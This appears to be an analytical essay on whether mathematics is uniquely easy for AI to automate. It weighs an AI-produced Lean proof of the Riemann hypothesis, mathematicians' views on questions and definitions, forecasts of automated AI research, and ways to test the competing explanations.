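An earlier milestone in mathematics disappointed people who expected it to preview progress everywhere else. In 2023 Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to do anything a person can. Sanderson thought winning gold would be just another benchmark, and he was right. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Grant Sanderson*, recorded before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, the two discussed whether that proof would be any different.

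Sanderson thought it would depend on the kind of proof. The proof might connect two distant fields, as when the number theorist Hugh Montgomery showed the physicist Freeman Dyson a formula about the Riemann hypothesis and Dyson recognised it from the study of atomic nuclei. Language models are trained on both fields, so they should be good at finding such links, but Sanderson doubted that a lack of such links was why AI models were poor at editing video. The proof might instead require a large new theory, and he would be surprised if AI that could build one had little effect on the rest of the economy. Or the proof might come from sheer hard work, with a chain of reasoning so long that people learned little from it.

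The proof is 17 million lines of Lean with no readable version, so it looks most like the product of hard work, although it may contain new theory. If hard work was enough, the proof is impressive evidence of what AI can do with persistence and a reliable checker, but we can infer little from it about video editing. It is more relevant to AI research, where Patel thinks persistence will also achieve a lot.

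Some work is valuable in ways that no quick check can detect. Around 1770 Joseph-Louis Lagrange began to study equations by asking what happens to an expression when you swap its variables. For example, a + b + c + d always stays the same, but a + bc + d sometimes changes. He was looking for a general formula for equations of the fifth degree, and this didn't give him one. Some fifty years later, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no such formula exists. Évariste Galois then developed the study of symmetry into the beginnings of group theory, but the academy in Paris rejected his work, and he died after a duel in 1832. Camille Jordan published something like the modern theory only in 1870, and physicists didn't use it to predict quarks until the 1960s.

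Patel concluded that it can take a century to find out whether a new concept is useful. Sanderson added that expert readers at the time would have been poor judges too, since they rejected Galois's work. He suggested rewarding AI for ideas that explain a lot with very little, but didn't think that would be easy. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon take over inventing concepts, in mathematics or elsewhere. The difficulty of judging new concepts matters less for ordinary jobs, because few of them depend on ideas that take decades to judge.

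Another obstacle to automating ordinary jobs is that they are hard to repeat under identical conditions. Patel's example was online shopping. It is easy to check whether an AI model has ordered a parcel, yet models had been slow to learn to use websites. Patel guessed that developers couldn't repeat the task often enough. Amazon would block anyone who ran the same checkout a thousand times at once, and copying every website would take a lot of work. With code, developers can make hundreds of identical copies of a project and have a model attempt the same change in each, so any difference in the results must come from what the model did. Nobody can restart a new business or a day's trading from the same point.

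Many tasks may therefore lag behind mathematics even though they are easy to check. But models need so many attempts only because they learn so little from each one. Todd thinks the search for more efficient learning methods is probably itself a checkable task, and AI could find them in as little as a year. With a good enough method, the shop's 12 results a year might be plenty. The forecast that other fields will soon follow depends largely on finding such methods.

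### Erdil and Kokotajlo

In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree about how likely this is to happen soon. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027.

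Erdil's main doubt concerns a feedback loop in which a company has a fixed number of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, and better AI finds more efficient ways to use them, which leads to still better AI. To produce about ten years of progress in six months, the loop would have to multiply efficiency many times before it ran out of improvements. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak, and gives it a 10–20% chance of happening within three years.

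Much depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Suppose that the first improvement takes a year and that each one doubles the speed of research. If every improvement requires the same amount of research, the second takes six months and the third takes three, so any number of them would fit into two years. But if each requires three times as much research as the one before, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months. Progress then slows even though the AI researchers keep getting faster.

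Kokotajlo puts the chance of such an explosion above 50%. He expects progress to speed up greatly once AI does all the research, and thinks AI's weaknesses, such as its need for huge amounts of data, will then disappear fairly quickly.

Kokotajlo has recently become more confident. In August 2026 he gave a 50% chance that, before 2029, a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. By November, Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues, including him, all thought this would probably happen in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

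The biggest reason for the change was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Even in the group's most aggressive model, the chance of so much acceleration by November had been below 4%. This evidence favours Kokotajlo's view, but it comes from a single company, and a doubling is still far short of ten years of progress in six months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of automated AI research in 2027 below 50%, though not far below.

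Erdil also expects AI to advance quickly. He expects that in 2027 it will beat any video game sold on the online shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. His median date for full automation is 2040, so most other work could follow mathematics well before then.

Even if AI could do every job, businesses would still have to adopt it. Arvind Narayanan, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), takes recursive self-improvement seriously but argues that nothing companies achieve in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. The slow replacement of telephone exchanges is a precedent. Mathematics has an advantage here that better AI won't remove, because one company can prove a theorem for the whole world, while thousands of firms would each have to change how they do their accounts.

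## The case that proof has been automated but mathematics has not

Before an AI system could prove the Riemann hypothesis, someone had to propose it, as Bernhard Riemann did in 1859. The system that proved it 167 years later worked on a statement that experts had already written into Mathlib. Some people conclude that AI has automated proving and left much of the rest of mathematics to people. If they are right, many comparisons between mathematics and other work are unfair, because they compare the most automated part of mathematics with the whole of another job.

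### What Ord thinks remains

In his August 2026 essay *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, Toby Ord points out that people have been automating mathematics for more than a century. Eminent mathematicians used to spend about half their working lives on numerical calculation, until calculators and computers took it over. In the past 40 years, programs like Mathematica have taken over much of symbolic manipulation, such as solving equations and finding integrals. Few mathematicians minded these changes. Ord thinks AI is now automating proof, and that two more important activities remain: asking the right questions and founding new fields.

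A new field lets people ask questions that they could not state before. Until the 17th century, nobody had the concepts to ask about the expected value or variance of a gamble. In the 19th century, mathematicians began to study curved spaces and spaces with more than three dimensions. Ord says that someone could have explained the key ideas to Euclid in an afternoon, with drawings in the sand, yet nobody thought of them for another two thousand years. Few people did mathematics for most of that time, so the delay makes the ideas seem harder to find than they were. But the example still shows that an idea can be hard to find even if it is easy to understand and needs no long proof.

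Ord claims only that there is very little evidence either way about whether current AI systems can do these activities. He allows that AI may take them over, perhaps very quickly.

### Counting the possible questions

Ord argues that even a machine that could prove anything would need good questions, because there are far too many statements to try them all. Suppose that a line in a journal has 80 characters, each one of 100 symbols. There are then 100⁸⁰, or 10¹⁶⁰, possible lines, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A machine that settled a million a second until the last stars burn out, perhaps 100 trillion years from now, would get through about 3 × 10²⁷ lines.

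Most of these lines are gibberish, but even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ made sense, 10⁶⁰ would remain, which is still too many to check. A machine that could instantly recognise an interesting question wouldn't solve this, because it would still have to check each one. Mathematicians must therefore have some way of reaching good questions without first going through the bad ones.

The calculation is correct, but it only rules out finding good questions by trying every possibility. There are also far too many possible proofs to try them all, and AI still finds proofs. Whatever guides a model towards a proof might also guide it towards a good question.

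Ord's point about training is more convincing. Lean can check a model's proofs, but no program can check whether a question is a good one, so developers have no good benchmark or reward for training models to ask good questions. Models might still have picked up this skill from reading mathematics or from learning to prove things, but it is hard to see where else they would have got it. This is Wei's verifier's law applied within mathematics, and it predicts that AI will be much better at proving theorems than at asking questions.

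### How much of a theorem is in the question?

Ord also tries to measure how much of the work lies in finding the question. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes/no question whose answers are equally likely. Choosing one of 100 symbols takes about 6.6 bits, so a line of 80 symbols contains about 532 bits. If someone asks whether the statement on that line is true, only the one-bit answer is missing, so the question already contains 531 of the theorem's 532 bits. If people were already 90% sure of the answer, learning it adds only about half a bit on average. Ord concludes that finding the right question can be half of the work or more.

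But the number of bits in a choice measures how many possibilities it excludes, not how much work it takes to choose well. A program that picks 80 symbols at random produces 532 bits in an instant, and they are almost certainly worthless. The answer to the Riemann hypothesis was a single bit, and people spent more than a century and a half failing to find it.

The count also gives the opposite result if the question asks for a proof. Even at one bit per line, the 17 million lines that prove the Riemann hypothesis contain about 32,000 times as much information as an 80-symbol statement. Ord may still be right that good questions are often the hard part, but we would have to look at how mathematicians work to find out.

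### Definitions and the theorem economy

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis says that one of his best theorems was easy to prove and easy to state exactly. The hard part was sensing that there should be a theorem of that kind and finding definitions that made it easy to express. He later used one of these definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, the result that made his reputation. Bessis also quotes the Fields Medalist Peter Scholze, who spent months finding a name for a concept he called "diamonds" and another two or three years finding the right definition, and who found the proofs far easier.

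Bessis uses "theorem economy" to mean the way mathematicians reward each other. New concepts create much of the value, but jobs and prizes go to people who prove hard theorems. This worked fairly well because people seldom proved a hard theorem without finding a new concept on the way, so a proof was good evidence that its author had found one. An AI system can prove the theorem without giving anyone a concept they can use. Bessis imagined an AI company proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2 million lines of Lean that nobody could understand. He didn't expect exactly this to happen, but it did, and the proof was 17 million lines long.

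Bessis takes his view of the purpose of mathematics from William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982. When an undergraduate asked online what an ordinary person could contribute to mathematics, Thurston replied, "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Thurston thought even Fermat's Last Theorem mattered mainly because the attempts to prove it led to mathematics that increased people's understanding.

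In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists made a similar argument in a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields of mathematics, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding and warn that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. More than 7,000 people signed it within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). In one of the responses, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that what counts as understanding has changed before. No single mathematician can fully absorb the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups. It may also take a whole community to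 interpret what AI produces.

One of the best illustrations of the declaration's point comes from someone who didn't sign it. Timothy Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He started with cubes and looked at the differences between them:

- The cubes are 1, 8, 27, 64, 125.
- The differences between neighbouring cubes are 7, 19, 37, 61.
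- The differences between those are 12, 18, 24.
- The next differences are 6 and 6, and they stay at 6 however far the list goes.

He found that fourth powers end in a row of 24s in the same way, and then the general rule that nth powers end in a row of n × (n − 1) × … × 1. He made no progress on the theorem, but he might never have looked for the rule if someone had given him a proof.

Suspicion is fair when mathematicians say that proof was never the point just as AI gets good at it. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) complains about people who respond to each AI success by saying that nobody ever doubted it and that the real test is something AI hasn't done yet. This is a good objection to anyone who used to name the Millennium Prize problems as the real test, but it doesn't apply to Thurston, who died in 2012. Bessis admits that the argument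 sounds like an all-too-convenient excuse, and he partly blames mathematicians for having long rewarded theorems and treated explanation as second-rate work.

Proving also matters more to mathematicians than some of these arguments suggest. After OpenAI released its large batch of results in October, Hugo Duminil-Copin, who signed the declaration, said, "They have annihilated my field of research" (Thompson, 2026, *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*). He is unlikely to have said this if he thought proof was a minor part of mathematics.

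### A possible gap within proving

Gowers thinks people may also have kept an advantage in some kinds of proof. *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) considers the results that language models had produced by early August, including OpenAI's solutions to ten major problems. Gowers starts with two obvious strengths of the models, which are that they know a great deal of mathematics and are fast enough to make many unsuccessful attempts. Experts were often amazed that a model had solved a problem, but on a closer look decided that a suitable specialist could have found the same approach with one small hint.

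The models seemed to lack a "nose" for whether an approach was getting anywhere, a weakness that does much more harm in long searches than in short ones. Suppose a proof takes five steps, with ten plausible ways to take each one. A mathematician who can dismiss eight of the ten options each time has only 32 paths to try, but a computer may be able to manage without this skill by trying all 100,000. If the proof takes 20 steps, the mathematician's method leaves about a million paths, while the full 10²⁰ are far too many even for a computer.

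When Gowers discussed open problems with ChatGPT, it often said that it had reduced the problem to a narrower one. This sounded promising until it had happened five times without obvious progress. He suggests two reasons why training might not fix this. Published proofs leave out the wrong turns, so models are trained on few examples of people recognising one. Also, a system that can explore thousands of dead ends has little need to learn to avoid them, although developers could try penalising it for each one.

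Gowers expected models to improve very quickly, and said that his post might soon be interesting mainly as a record of that August. Three months later, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. A system could hardly write 17 million lines that lead to a proof without being good at dismissing bad options, so this gap has probably become much smaller.

The test Gowers proposed is harder to apply. He would be convinced by a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which asks how many points one can choose from a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. The method was completely different from anything he had thought of trying, and other mathematicians rushed to learn what they could do with it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may contain a method as good, but nobody can tell until someone can follow the argument.

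### Can AI ask questions and make definitions?

Some evidence comes from First Proof, in which eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research in February 2026. Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, judged that AI systems had together solved six to eight of them. Bessis quotes Litt's observation that the mathematicians often developed useful new objects and terms while writing their solutions, whereas the models "usually just plow ahead". This compares humans and models directly on the same problems, but there were only ten problems, the models are now many months out of date, and Bessis says the questions were closer to technical lemmas than to serious papers. A lemma that takes a few pages may not need new concepts.

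In early 2026, the start-up Math Inc used AI to formalize Maryna Viazovska's theorems about the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. The resulting 200,000 lines of Lean angered people who work on the Mathlib library. They wanted what the mathematician Alex Kontorovich calls canonization, which means turning a one-off formalization into general, reusable mathematics that fits the rest of the library. Canonization often changes the definitions and sometimes even the theorem. Bessis judged that AI models could barely do it.

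AlphaProof provides some evidence on the other side. When it was stuck on a problem, a language model posed variants of that problem, and these helped AlphaProof solve more of the original problems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis must also contain a huge number of intermediate statements that the AI system had to choose. So AI can ask useful questions when it already has a problem to solve, and a program can reward it for questions that help solve that problem. It is much less clear what to reward when there is no original problem.

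One of Bessis's stories also suggests that making definitions may be less special than he thinks. The definition he was proudest of felt like a stroke of genius, but he then discovered that it was essentially equivalent to a construction in a distant branch of mathematics. He says a good language model might have noticed the similarity before he finished and beaten him to the result. He expects the existing literature to contain a gigantic number of unnoticed connections like this. If many new concepts already exist in other fields, AI's training across many fields should help it find them.

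In September 2026, Litt wrote in *A beginning for mathematics* that AI systems "arguably" do worse than people at building theories, asking questions and explaining. Litt follows these systems closely, and this cautious judgement fits Ord's view that the evidence is thin.

### What a Millennium Prize problem proves

Patel replied to Ord that AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem anyway. That is a good answer to anyone who thought such a hard problem would require the ability to ask deep questions or found new fields. It also supports Bessis's claim that a famous proof is no longer good evidence of a new concept.

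People may have supplied some of the concepts beforehand. In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, the mathematician Nestor Guillen (2026) describes a closely related result that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge announced a day before OpenAI announced its own. Their result concerns equations for fluids without viscosity, and Buckmaster gave considerable credit for its construction to the ideas of the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. People had therefore already made important progress on problems of this kind, though this doesn't show that OpenAI's system relied on the same ideas.

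Patel's reply is consistent with Ord's claim that a machine could automate proof completely and still leave deep work undone. Ord never claimed that AI would need to ask good questions to prove hard theorems. With the Navier–Stokes problem, for example, people had already posed the question, understood why it mattered and offered a million dollars for a solution. But if answering other people's questions is enough to speed up AI research, as Patel expects, the missing abilities may make little difference to how soon AI can do other jobs.

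### Why saving hours adds up to only 50%

If AI has automated only one part of mathematics, that would also explain why many mathematicians have gained less from it than the headlines suggest. The pseudonymous blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimates that AI makes them about 50% more productive at mathematics, even though it often does in a few minutes what used to take hours. The work also includes thinking of possible theorems, writing things down and reorganising them for clarity, and AI is still bad at some of these steps.

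Suppose that a piece of work used to take 30 hours. Someone who is 50% more productive finishes it in 20. If AI has cut some steps to almost nothing, those steps must have taken about 10 of the 30 hours. In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. With p = 1/3 and s = 30, the result is about 1.48. Raising s to 1,000 gives only 1.50, because the other 20 hours haven't changed. To make someone ten times as productive, AI would have to take over at least 90% of the work, measured by the time it used to take. Dynomight compares this to flying from London to Rome in a plane that is ten times faster, when you still have to get to the airport and wait to board.

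The 50% is one person's guess, but Aaron Pixton (2026), another mathematician, makes the same point. He says language models had a fairly small overall effect on his work because the activities they sped up had never taken much of his time.

The formula also assumes that people keep working in the same way, which dynomight doubts. If proofs take almost no effort, a mathematician can test twenty conjectures and study the ones that turn out to be true, instead of thinking hard about which one to attempt. Understanding the results would still take time. The formula applies equally to accountants, so a modest gain in productivity is not evidence that mathematics is especially hard to automate.

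### If AI learns to do the rest

In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) also describes a future in which AI becomes better than people at all of mathematics but progress stalls anyway. He stresses that it is not a prediction. In the story, universities in 2027 still reward people for publishing papers, so researchers have AI pick conjectures, prove them and write several short papers a day. Almost nobody reads these papers, including their authors. From 2029 the models also build theories and pose conjectures, but few people still engage with the results.

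Litt had already seen some signs of this. Three groups had produced very similar proofs of the same conjecture at almost the same time, and several colleagues had told him they were unwilling to discuss unfinished work because models are close to reconstructing a paper from a few key ideas.

In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt advises mathematicians against rebuilding their profession around skills AI still lacks, because models improve much faster than universities adapt. He thinks mathematicians will have plenty to do even if AI can do everything, because people will want to understand what it finds. The computer scientist Mark Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, similarly wants mathematicians to ask what they want to happen to their subject as well as what will happen to it. András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician writing in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics*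 (2026), also wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but sees no reason to keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

These are good reasons for people to go on doing mathematics, but they have little bearing on how easy it is to automate. If the product of mathematics is people's understanding, no machine can deliver it alone, and mathematics would be impossible to automate however good AI became. The same would be true of accounting if its product were the client's understanding of the business. To compare the two fairly, we should compare proving with the well-scoped parts of accounting, or everything mathematicians do with everything accountants do.

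## Which observations would tell these views apart

To decide between these views, we need observations that they can't all explain. Famous proofs are the most striking evidence in the debate, but they help little here. For example, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models. Hilton can explain this by saying that Lean could check the proof, Patel by saying that mathematics went first, and Ord by saying that proof is the part of mathematics that AI is now automating.

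### How much a famous proof should change our minds

Bayes' rule shows how far an observation should move us from one view to another. For two rival views A and B and an observation E, it says

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E | A) / P(E | B).

- P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities we give the two views before the observation.
- P(E | A) is the probability of the observation if A is true, and P(E | B) is its probability if B is true.
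- P(A | E) and P(B | E) are the probabilities we should give the views after the observation.

Suppose we start with even odds between the view that mathematics is easier to automate because computers can check the answers and the view that it was only automated first. AI then proves a famous conjecture, which the first view made 90% likely and the second made 80% likely. The probability of the first view rises from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%.

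Suppose that five years later AI is still far worse at accounting than at proving theorems. If this outcome was 70% likely under A and 20% likely under B, even odds become 3.5 to 1 in favor of A, and the probability of A rises to 78%. These numbers are only illustrations, but the size of the update always depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods, not on how impressive the observation is.

Two independent observations of the second kind would raise the probability of A from 50% to above 90%. Famous proofs would have the same effect only if there were 19 of them and each were independent of the others. They aren't independent, because a system that can prove one famous conjecture can probably prove another. A famous proof is therefore weak evidence for A, though it is very strong evidence that AI can prove hard theorems.

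The calculation also assumes that the views are mutually exclusive, although several could be partly true. For example, checking might explain half of mathematics' lead and something else the other half.

Two other explanations for AI's ability in mathematics are worth testing. The first is that companies worked hard on it. Hilton thinks they gave it priority mainly because it leads to general discoveries in machine learning, brings prestige and publicity, and is tractable. The second is that evolution misleads people about which tasks are hard. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1988 that abstract thought seems hard only because our species acquired it recently, while seeing and moving feel easy after a billion years of evolution. If so, mathematics might be easier for machines than its difficulty for people suggests.

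### Evidence that would separate the views

The most direct way to test whether laboratory effort explains mathematics' lead would be to give two teams the same money, chips and time. One would train a model to prove theorems, and the other would train one to plan a company's hiring. If effort is the explanation, both models should improve about equally.

Actual budgets are a poor substitute for this experiment, because companies spend more where they expect to succeed. A large budget for mathematics could cause progress, but it could also result from mathematics being easy to automate. Changes in spending are hard to interpret too. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build environments in which AI models practise using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. If AI models get better at office work as this spending grows,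 the cause could be the extra effort or the automatic checks that the environments provide.

Fields that AI companies have neglected can help show whether progress depends more on easy checking or on large investments. For example, one kind of chess puzzle asks for a legal game that reaches a given position in exactly 25 moves. A program can check an answer instantly, and anyone can generate more puzzles by playing random games, but AI companies have little reason to train models on them. A small team should be able to make rapid progress on these puzzles if easy checking matters more, but should struggle if progress depends on large investments.

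Mathematics usually offers both precise questions and fast checks, and biology can help separate their effects. Edison Scientific and FutureHouse's *The Millennium Problems for Biology* lists twelve challenges with exact tests of success. One is to freeze live mice for at least 24 hours and revive more than 99% of them without permanent harm. A biologist can tell whether someone has succeeded, but not within seconds. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts the almost free checks in mathematics with biomedical tests that are slow, costly and only partly informative. If AI meets these challenges as readily as it proves theorems, fast checks are probably less important than precise questions. If it doesn't, slow checks may be the reason, but so may the need for someone to carry out the experiments.

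Comparing different parts of mathematics avoids some of these difficulties, since the same models can attempt them all. In Li and Litt's *Daniel Litt* (2026), Litt says that models can grind through calculations and combine known techniques, but he thinks they are weaker at building theories and asking questions. A better test would have specialists rate a mix of questions from models and mathematicians without knowing who wrote which. The specialists could misjudge which questions will prove fruitful, so it would also help to check some years later which ones had led to new work.

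However, checking can't explain every difference within mathematics, as AlphaProof's weakness in combinatorics showed. Litt gave another example in an earlier interview with Epoch AI: models were better at inequalities than at algebraic geometry, perhaps because there was more training data for inequalities and writing code was more useful for solving them.

To test the checking view more directly, researchers could train three copies of a model on the same problems with the same computing power. One would learn from Lean's checks of its proofs, another from the ratings of a language model that sometimes accepts false proofs, and the third only by imitating published proofs. Researchers would use Lean to grade all three on new problems. If the copy trained with Lean did no better than the others, reliable checking would be a poor explanation for AI's lead in mathematics. If it did much better,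 that would show that checking helps in mathematics, but not that AI lags in accounting because it lacks a reliable checker. To test that, researchers would have to build a good checker for some accounting task and see whether AI caught up.

Researchers could train a model further on mathematics alone, then test whether it had also become better at other work, such as drafting contracts. Hilton expects such transfer to be limited, because specialised mathematical ability seems to carry over only a little in people, and machine learning usually transfers worse. If transfer were large, it would matter much less that computers can't check most other work, because training on mathematics would make models better at that work anyway.

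The lag before other fields catch up would also help distinguish these views, but only if it is very short or very long. A lag of two years would fit both Hilton's forecast and Todd's, while a lag of six months or ten years would favour one of them. The order in which fields catch up may be more informative. Hilton expects fields where work is hardest to check to take longest. If the evolutionary explanation is right, accounting should catch up early, because it is as new to our species as advanced mathematics, and folding laundry should catch up late.

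The standard must also be the same in both fields. The lag would look too short if we counted from the first proof of a Millennium Prize problem to the first time AI did a junior accountant's routine work.

The table gives each view's predictions. Most are inferences, because few people who hold these views have made such specific predictions.

| Observation | Answers can be checked | Mathematics only went first | Only proof is automated | Laboratory effort | Human evolution |
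|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI proves a famous conjecture | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Equal research spending on mathematics and a field that is hard to check | Mathematics improves much faster | Mathematics leads, but the gap soon narrows | Proving improves faster than asking questions | Similar progress | Similar progress in other abstract work, slower progress in physical skills |
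| A small team trains AI in a neglected field with good automatic checks | Fast progress | Fast progress | Fast progress on well-scoped problems | Slow progress until spending rises | Fast progress if the skill is abstract |
| Proving and asking questions, side by side | Proving far ahead | Proving ahead for a short time | Proving far ahead | The gap follows spending | Little difference |
| Training on mathematics without a reliable checker | Much slower progress | Slower progress until learning methods improve | No clear prediction | Little change if spending stays the same | Little change |
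| Transfer to untrained tasks | Limited | Larger as learning methods improve | Better for well-scoped problems than for finding questions | No clear prediction | Good for abstract work, poor for physical skills |
| Lag before other fields catch up | Two to five years or more, longest where checking is hardest | A couple of years or less | Short for well-scoped work, unknown for the rest | Depends on when spending shifts | Short for abstract work, long for physical skills |

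The view that answers can be checked and the view that only proof is automated mostly agree, so this evidence is unlikely to favor one over the other.

### Choosing a unit

Predictions that one field will be "ahead" or improve "faster" need a unit. People commonly use four:

- **Human time:** how long a task takes a skilled person. A time horizon is the length of task that AI completes half the time.
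- **Human percentile:** the share of people whom AI outperforms.
- **Cost per task:** what AI costs, often compared with what a person costs.
- **Share of a job:** how much of the working time AI could take over.

Human time, percentile and cost can each mislead. Litt told Epoch AI that human time is a poor measure of difficulty. The best students have about an hour and a half for each problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but many professional mathematicians would take longer. A percentile depends on the comparison group, since a model that matches the median research mathematician proves theorems better than almost all adults. Costs change with prices and how many failed attempts we include.

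Measures of AI's effect on whole jobs can leave unclear what AI does in them, because AI can affect a job a great deal without doing most of it. For example, Harris (2025), in *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?*, reports that Microsoft researchers put mathematicians on a list of the 40 jobs that generative AI was most likely to affect.

The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. Here is an invented example:

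| Unit | Mathematician's work | Bookkeeper's work | Field that is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 40 hours | 4 hours | Mathematics |
| Percentile among professionals | 95th | 50th | Mathematics |
| Cost of a typical task, AI against a person | $500 against $4,000 | $2 against $160 | Bookkeeping |
| Share of the job | 20% | 60% | Bookkeeping |

All of these figures could be true at once. The AI system handles longer and harder tasks in mathematics, but saves a larger share of the cost in bookkeeping, where it is 80 times cheaper than a person, compared with 8 times in mathematics. It also does more of a bookkeeper's job than of a mathematician's, because mathematicians spend much of their time on things other than proving.

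Which of the four units is right depends on what "easier" means. If it means that machines can do a larger share of the work, we should measure that share. If it means that machines need less effort, we should compare the effort they need on tasks that take people the same time. Either way, we should choose the unit before looking at the results.

### Problems, failures and benchmarks

Even with a good unit, a comparison can go wrong if the tasks are a biased sample. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) describes a new way to do mathematics, which is to find an open problem that a well-regarded mathematician liked enough to write down and publicise, give it to a language model with some encouragement, and wait an hour or two. Such problems may be harder than average, because experts have already tried some of them. But someone has already turned a vague question into a precise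 one, which is true of few of the requests an accountant receives.

Unreported failures make success rates look too high. In Patel's interview *Terence Tao*, recorded months before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, Tao said that AI tools looked amazing if you followed the successes on social media, but solved only 1% or 2% of Erdős problems in systematic tests. Models have since become much better, but unreported failures still make their success rates hard to judge. A system that solves 1% of 600 problems and a system that solves half of 12 both produce six successes. If their developers announce only those successes, outsiders can't tell which system is better.

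Tao wanted standard sets of problems, so that people wouldn't have to rely on companies that publish only their successes. OpenAI partly addressed this concern in October, when it disclosed how many problems its model had attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the total at about 4,000, of which 372 led to results.

Failed attempts also add to the computing used per result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The model made nearly 11 attempts for each result, so if the failed attempts took just as much computing, the total is about 32 hours per result. This is only a rough correction, because the failures may have used more or less.

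Unreported failures probably inflate AI's apparent success rate more in mathematics than in office work, because someone who asks AI for a proof and doesn't get one can give up without telling anyone, while a customer who receives a wrong bill complains.

Choosing which tasks to discuss can make a pattern appear where none exists. Narayanan (2026) says in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the supposed rule that what is hard for people is easy for AI, and vice versa. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI, so that the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated. Researchers take little interest in tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. If we leave those out, each of the remaining 200 tasks is easy for one and hard for the other, and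 the rule seems to hold perfectly.

Benchmarks can hide a real difference in a similar way because, as Wei noted, most popular ones contain only tasks that are easy to check. The list of biology problems is openly limited in this way. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 027* that the list includes only problems that a standard laboratory can check within days to weeks. That is sensible for a list of challenges, but if all twelve were solved, we would learn little about the biology left out.

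If AI succeeded at 80% of the accounting tasks that are easy to mark and 20% of the others, and accountants did equal numbers of each, it would succeed at 50% of their tasks overall. But a benchmark of only the easily marked tasks would show 80%. If AI also proved 80% of the theorems in a mathematics benchmark, the two fields would seem equally easy to automate. The accounting benchmark would reveal the difference only if it included the other tasks, which experienced accountants would have to mark by hand, even though they would sometimes disagree.

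## What AI has proved, and what the counts show

In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. People marked the proofs, which were in ordinary prose. Every Olympiad problem has a known solution that a good student can find in a few hours. Since then, attention has moved to open problems, where nobody knows beforehand whether a solution exists or how hard it would be to find. To judge AI's record on open problems, we need to know how often it fails as well as how often it succeeds.

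### Early tests on Erdős problems

In December 2025 Google DeepMind gave Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini model, all 700 Erdős problems that Thomas Bloom's website then listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what happened. Aletheia wrote informal proofs and checked them itself, and it returned 212 answers that it considered potentially correct. Mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of them:

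- 137 were fundamentally flawed.
- 50 were valid but answered a question Erdős hadn't meant to ask, as Aristotle's proof of Problem 124 did.
- 13 answered the intended question.

Nine of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia had found the published solutions to five and rediscovered solutions to the other four. That leaves four apparently new results from 700 problems, or 0.6%, and two of these settled only part of a problem. The team's experts thought none of the four would make a research paper by itself.

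The hardest part for the mathematicians was finding out whether a solution was new. At one point they had counted nine new solutions, but further searching reduced the number to four. One of the problems was a variant of a question from the 2012 test that selected China's Olympiad team.

Informal proofs also left room for disagreement. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first solution to Problem 1051, which asks when a certain kind of infinite sum is irrational. Four accepted it, but the fifth thought one step was too vague, and they still disagreed after discussing it. Aletheia and several mathematicians later generalized the result in a research paper. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes an AI system that then formalized that paper's theorems in 8,513 lines of Lean, which shows that the argument can be made rigorous.

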